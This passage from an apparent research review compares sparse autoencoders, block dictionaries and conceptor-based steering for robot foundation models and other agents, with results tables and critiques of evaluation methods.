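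*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* compares such blocks with SAEs on VLAs, mainly MolmoAct2. The researchers fitted both kinds of dictionary to about 52 million token activations from 45,344 recorded episodes. Each dictionary described a token with 63 numbers, using either 21 active blocks of three or 63 active SAE features. One block represented both sides of the gripper and how far it was open, while the SAE had a separate feature for each side.

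To compare how well they steer a policy, the researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a tabletop, told the policy to pick up one and edited features to make it reach for the other. They edited features at the noun in the instruction, at the image patches or at the token that is decoded into the policy's action. For each location, they searched for a small set of features that gave at least 75% of the effect of replacing the whole activation, then tested that set on new cases. The table shows how much of the full effect each set kept in those cases.

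| Where the edit was made | Blocks edited | Effect with blocks | SAE features edited | Effect with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action token | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Using blocks leaves fewer features to interpret but doesn't make the edit smaller. For the image patches, 20.4 blocks contain about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the SAE, and the SAE's edits worked better on new cases. At the action token, editing a single SAE feature was enough. This result doesn't rule out a curved representation of position, because a straight line can connect any two positions. Steering the arm to several positions in between would be a harder test.

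When the robot acted on the edited noun for a whole episode, it put the object chosen by the researchers in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with SAE features. Blocks did better in both steering directions for all three pairs of objects. But the block edits changed seven numbers on average, and the SAE edits only 2.5. Editing seven SAE features would show whether blocks did better because of the grouping or just because they changed more directions.

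### A single direction, a dictionary and a subspace

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, compared an SAE with both simpler and richer ways to make robot policies succeed more often. Their own method uses a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which activations vary most and shrinks the rest. If activations have variance v along some main direction, the conceptor multiplies that direction by

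v / (v + α⁻²),

where α is a setting. With α at 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with variance 0.1 keeps about 9%. COAST combines a conceptor for successful attempts with one for failures, to favour directions that matter in successes but not in failures. It then moves each activation part of the way towards the filtered version.

The simplest alternative was to add one dense direction, the difference between the average activations in successes and failures. For the SAE method, the researchers fitted a dictionary for each task and selected features that were, on average, at least twice as strong in one group as in the other. They combined these features into one direction and added it in the same way. The table shows the gain in success rate over the unchanged policy, in percentage points. COAST's figures are for the version that uses the same matrix throughout.

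| Policy and tasks | Dense direction | SAE direction | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 4 | 17 | 33 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 10 | 8 | 25 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The SAE direction beat the dense one in six of the seven rows, and COAST beat both in every row. Miao and colleagues estimate that the useful directions in π0.5 make up about 1% of the layer's 1,024 dimensions. That is roughly ten directions, too many for a single one to replace.

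The gains in the first two columns are probably too high. For each task, the researchers report the best of four steering strengths, and for the dense direction they chose that strength on the same 30 episodes they used to score it. If steering did nothing and the policy succeeded 40% of the time, the best of four independent sets of 30 episodes would still be about nine points above the true rate on average. Using the same starting conditions for every strength reduces this effect, but the gains for the dense direction could still be mostly noise. COAST's lead is more convincing because its protocol sets the strength on separate episodes.

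The SAE method also merges many features, which it chooses using labels for success and failure, so it doesn't test features individually. The results suggest that a dictionary can clean up a dense direction, but they don't show that any feature has a useful meaning. Grant and colleagues' experiment with meaningless instructions didn't use a dictionary to clean up a direction, and there the dense direction worked slightly better than 32 dictionary features.

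### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that comparisons like these test dictionaries on the wrong task, detecting known concepts instead of finding new ones. A dictionary's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so it is no surprise when a probe on the original does at least as well.

They also argue that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, but the feature is active on only half of those headlines. The researcher can still label every protest headline directly and test the idea without the feature. A detector that missed half of the protest headlines would be useless. This argument should apply well to games, where researchers can often use the simulator to check a suggested concept exactly.

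Their best example of a confirmed discovery comes from a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was already active after the first line, although the word came only at the end of the second. Changing the model's activations confirmed that it had planned the rhyme in advance.

Dictionaries may also be better at working with known concepts than earlier tests suggested. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, retested SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark on which they had steered language models less well than simple methods. They matched features to the tags users had given Stack Exchange posts, dropped features with little effect on the model's output and tuned the steering strength for each remaining feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, but was still less effective than asking for the concept in the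 prompt.

That is a better result for SAEs, but it still depended on labels, since the researchers used tags to choose and name the features. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, which excluded concepts that had no good feature in the dictionary.

For agents, the closest thing to a confirmed discovery may be the role of the pawn on g2 in BT4's missed checkmate. "Own pawn" is a familiar concept, but its role in the miss was unexpected, so it counts as an unknown in Peng and colleagues' sense. However, it explains only one position. The duplicate messages in Diplomacy are a weaker case because the features came from another model that read the agent's games.

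The robot study with blocks has stronger causal evidence, but the researchers were already looking for the concept it tested. They labelled 25 successful grasps and 81 moments when a robot was recovering from a failed grasp. One block in π0.5 was active at 56 of the 81 recovery moments and at none of the successful grasps. They used this block to find similar moments in the training data, then trained the policy again so that it did not learn from the actions around those moments, which were 1.38% of all actions.

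To test the new policy, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds, while the policy still succeeded in all 20 ordinary trials. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1.89 and 14.25 seconds.) When they chose the training data with a dense direction instead, the robot took 5.01 seconds and succeeded in only 65% of ordinary trials. The block was clearly more useful than the dense direction here, but they did not test an SAE feature this way.

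Researchers made the unexpected findings in Sokoban without a dictionary. They noticed the circles by watching the agent and found the separate short-range and long-range channels by inspecting the network. The earlier probes could not reveal this division because they used one label for a box's next push from a square, no matter how far ahead that push was.

Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain how the agent decides to leave one box partway through its plan, push another and then return to the first. A dictionary could help if one of its features became active before these switches. Changing that feature during play would show whether it controls when the agent switches.
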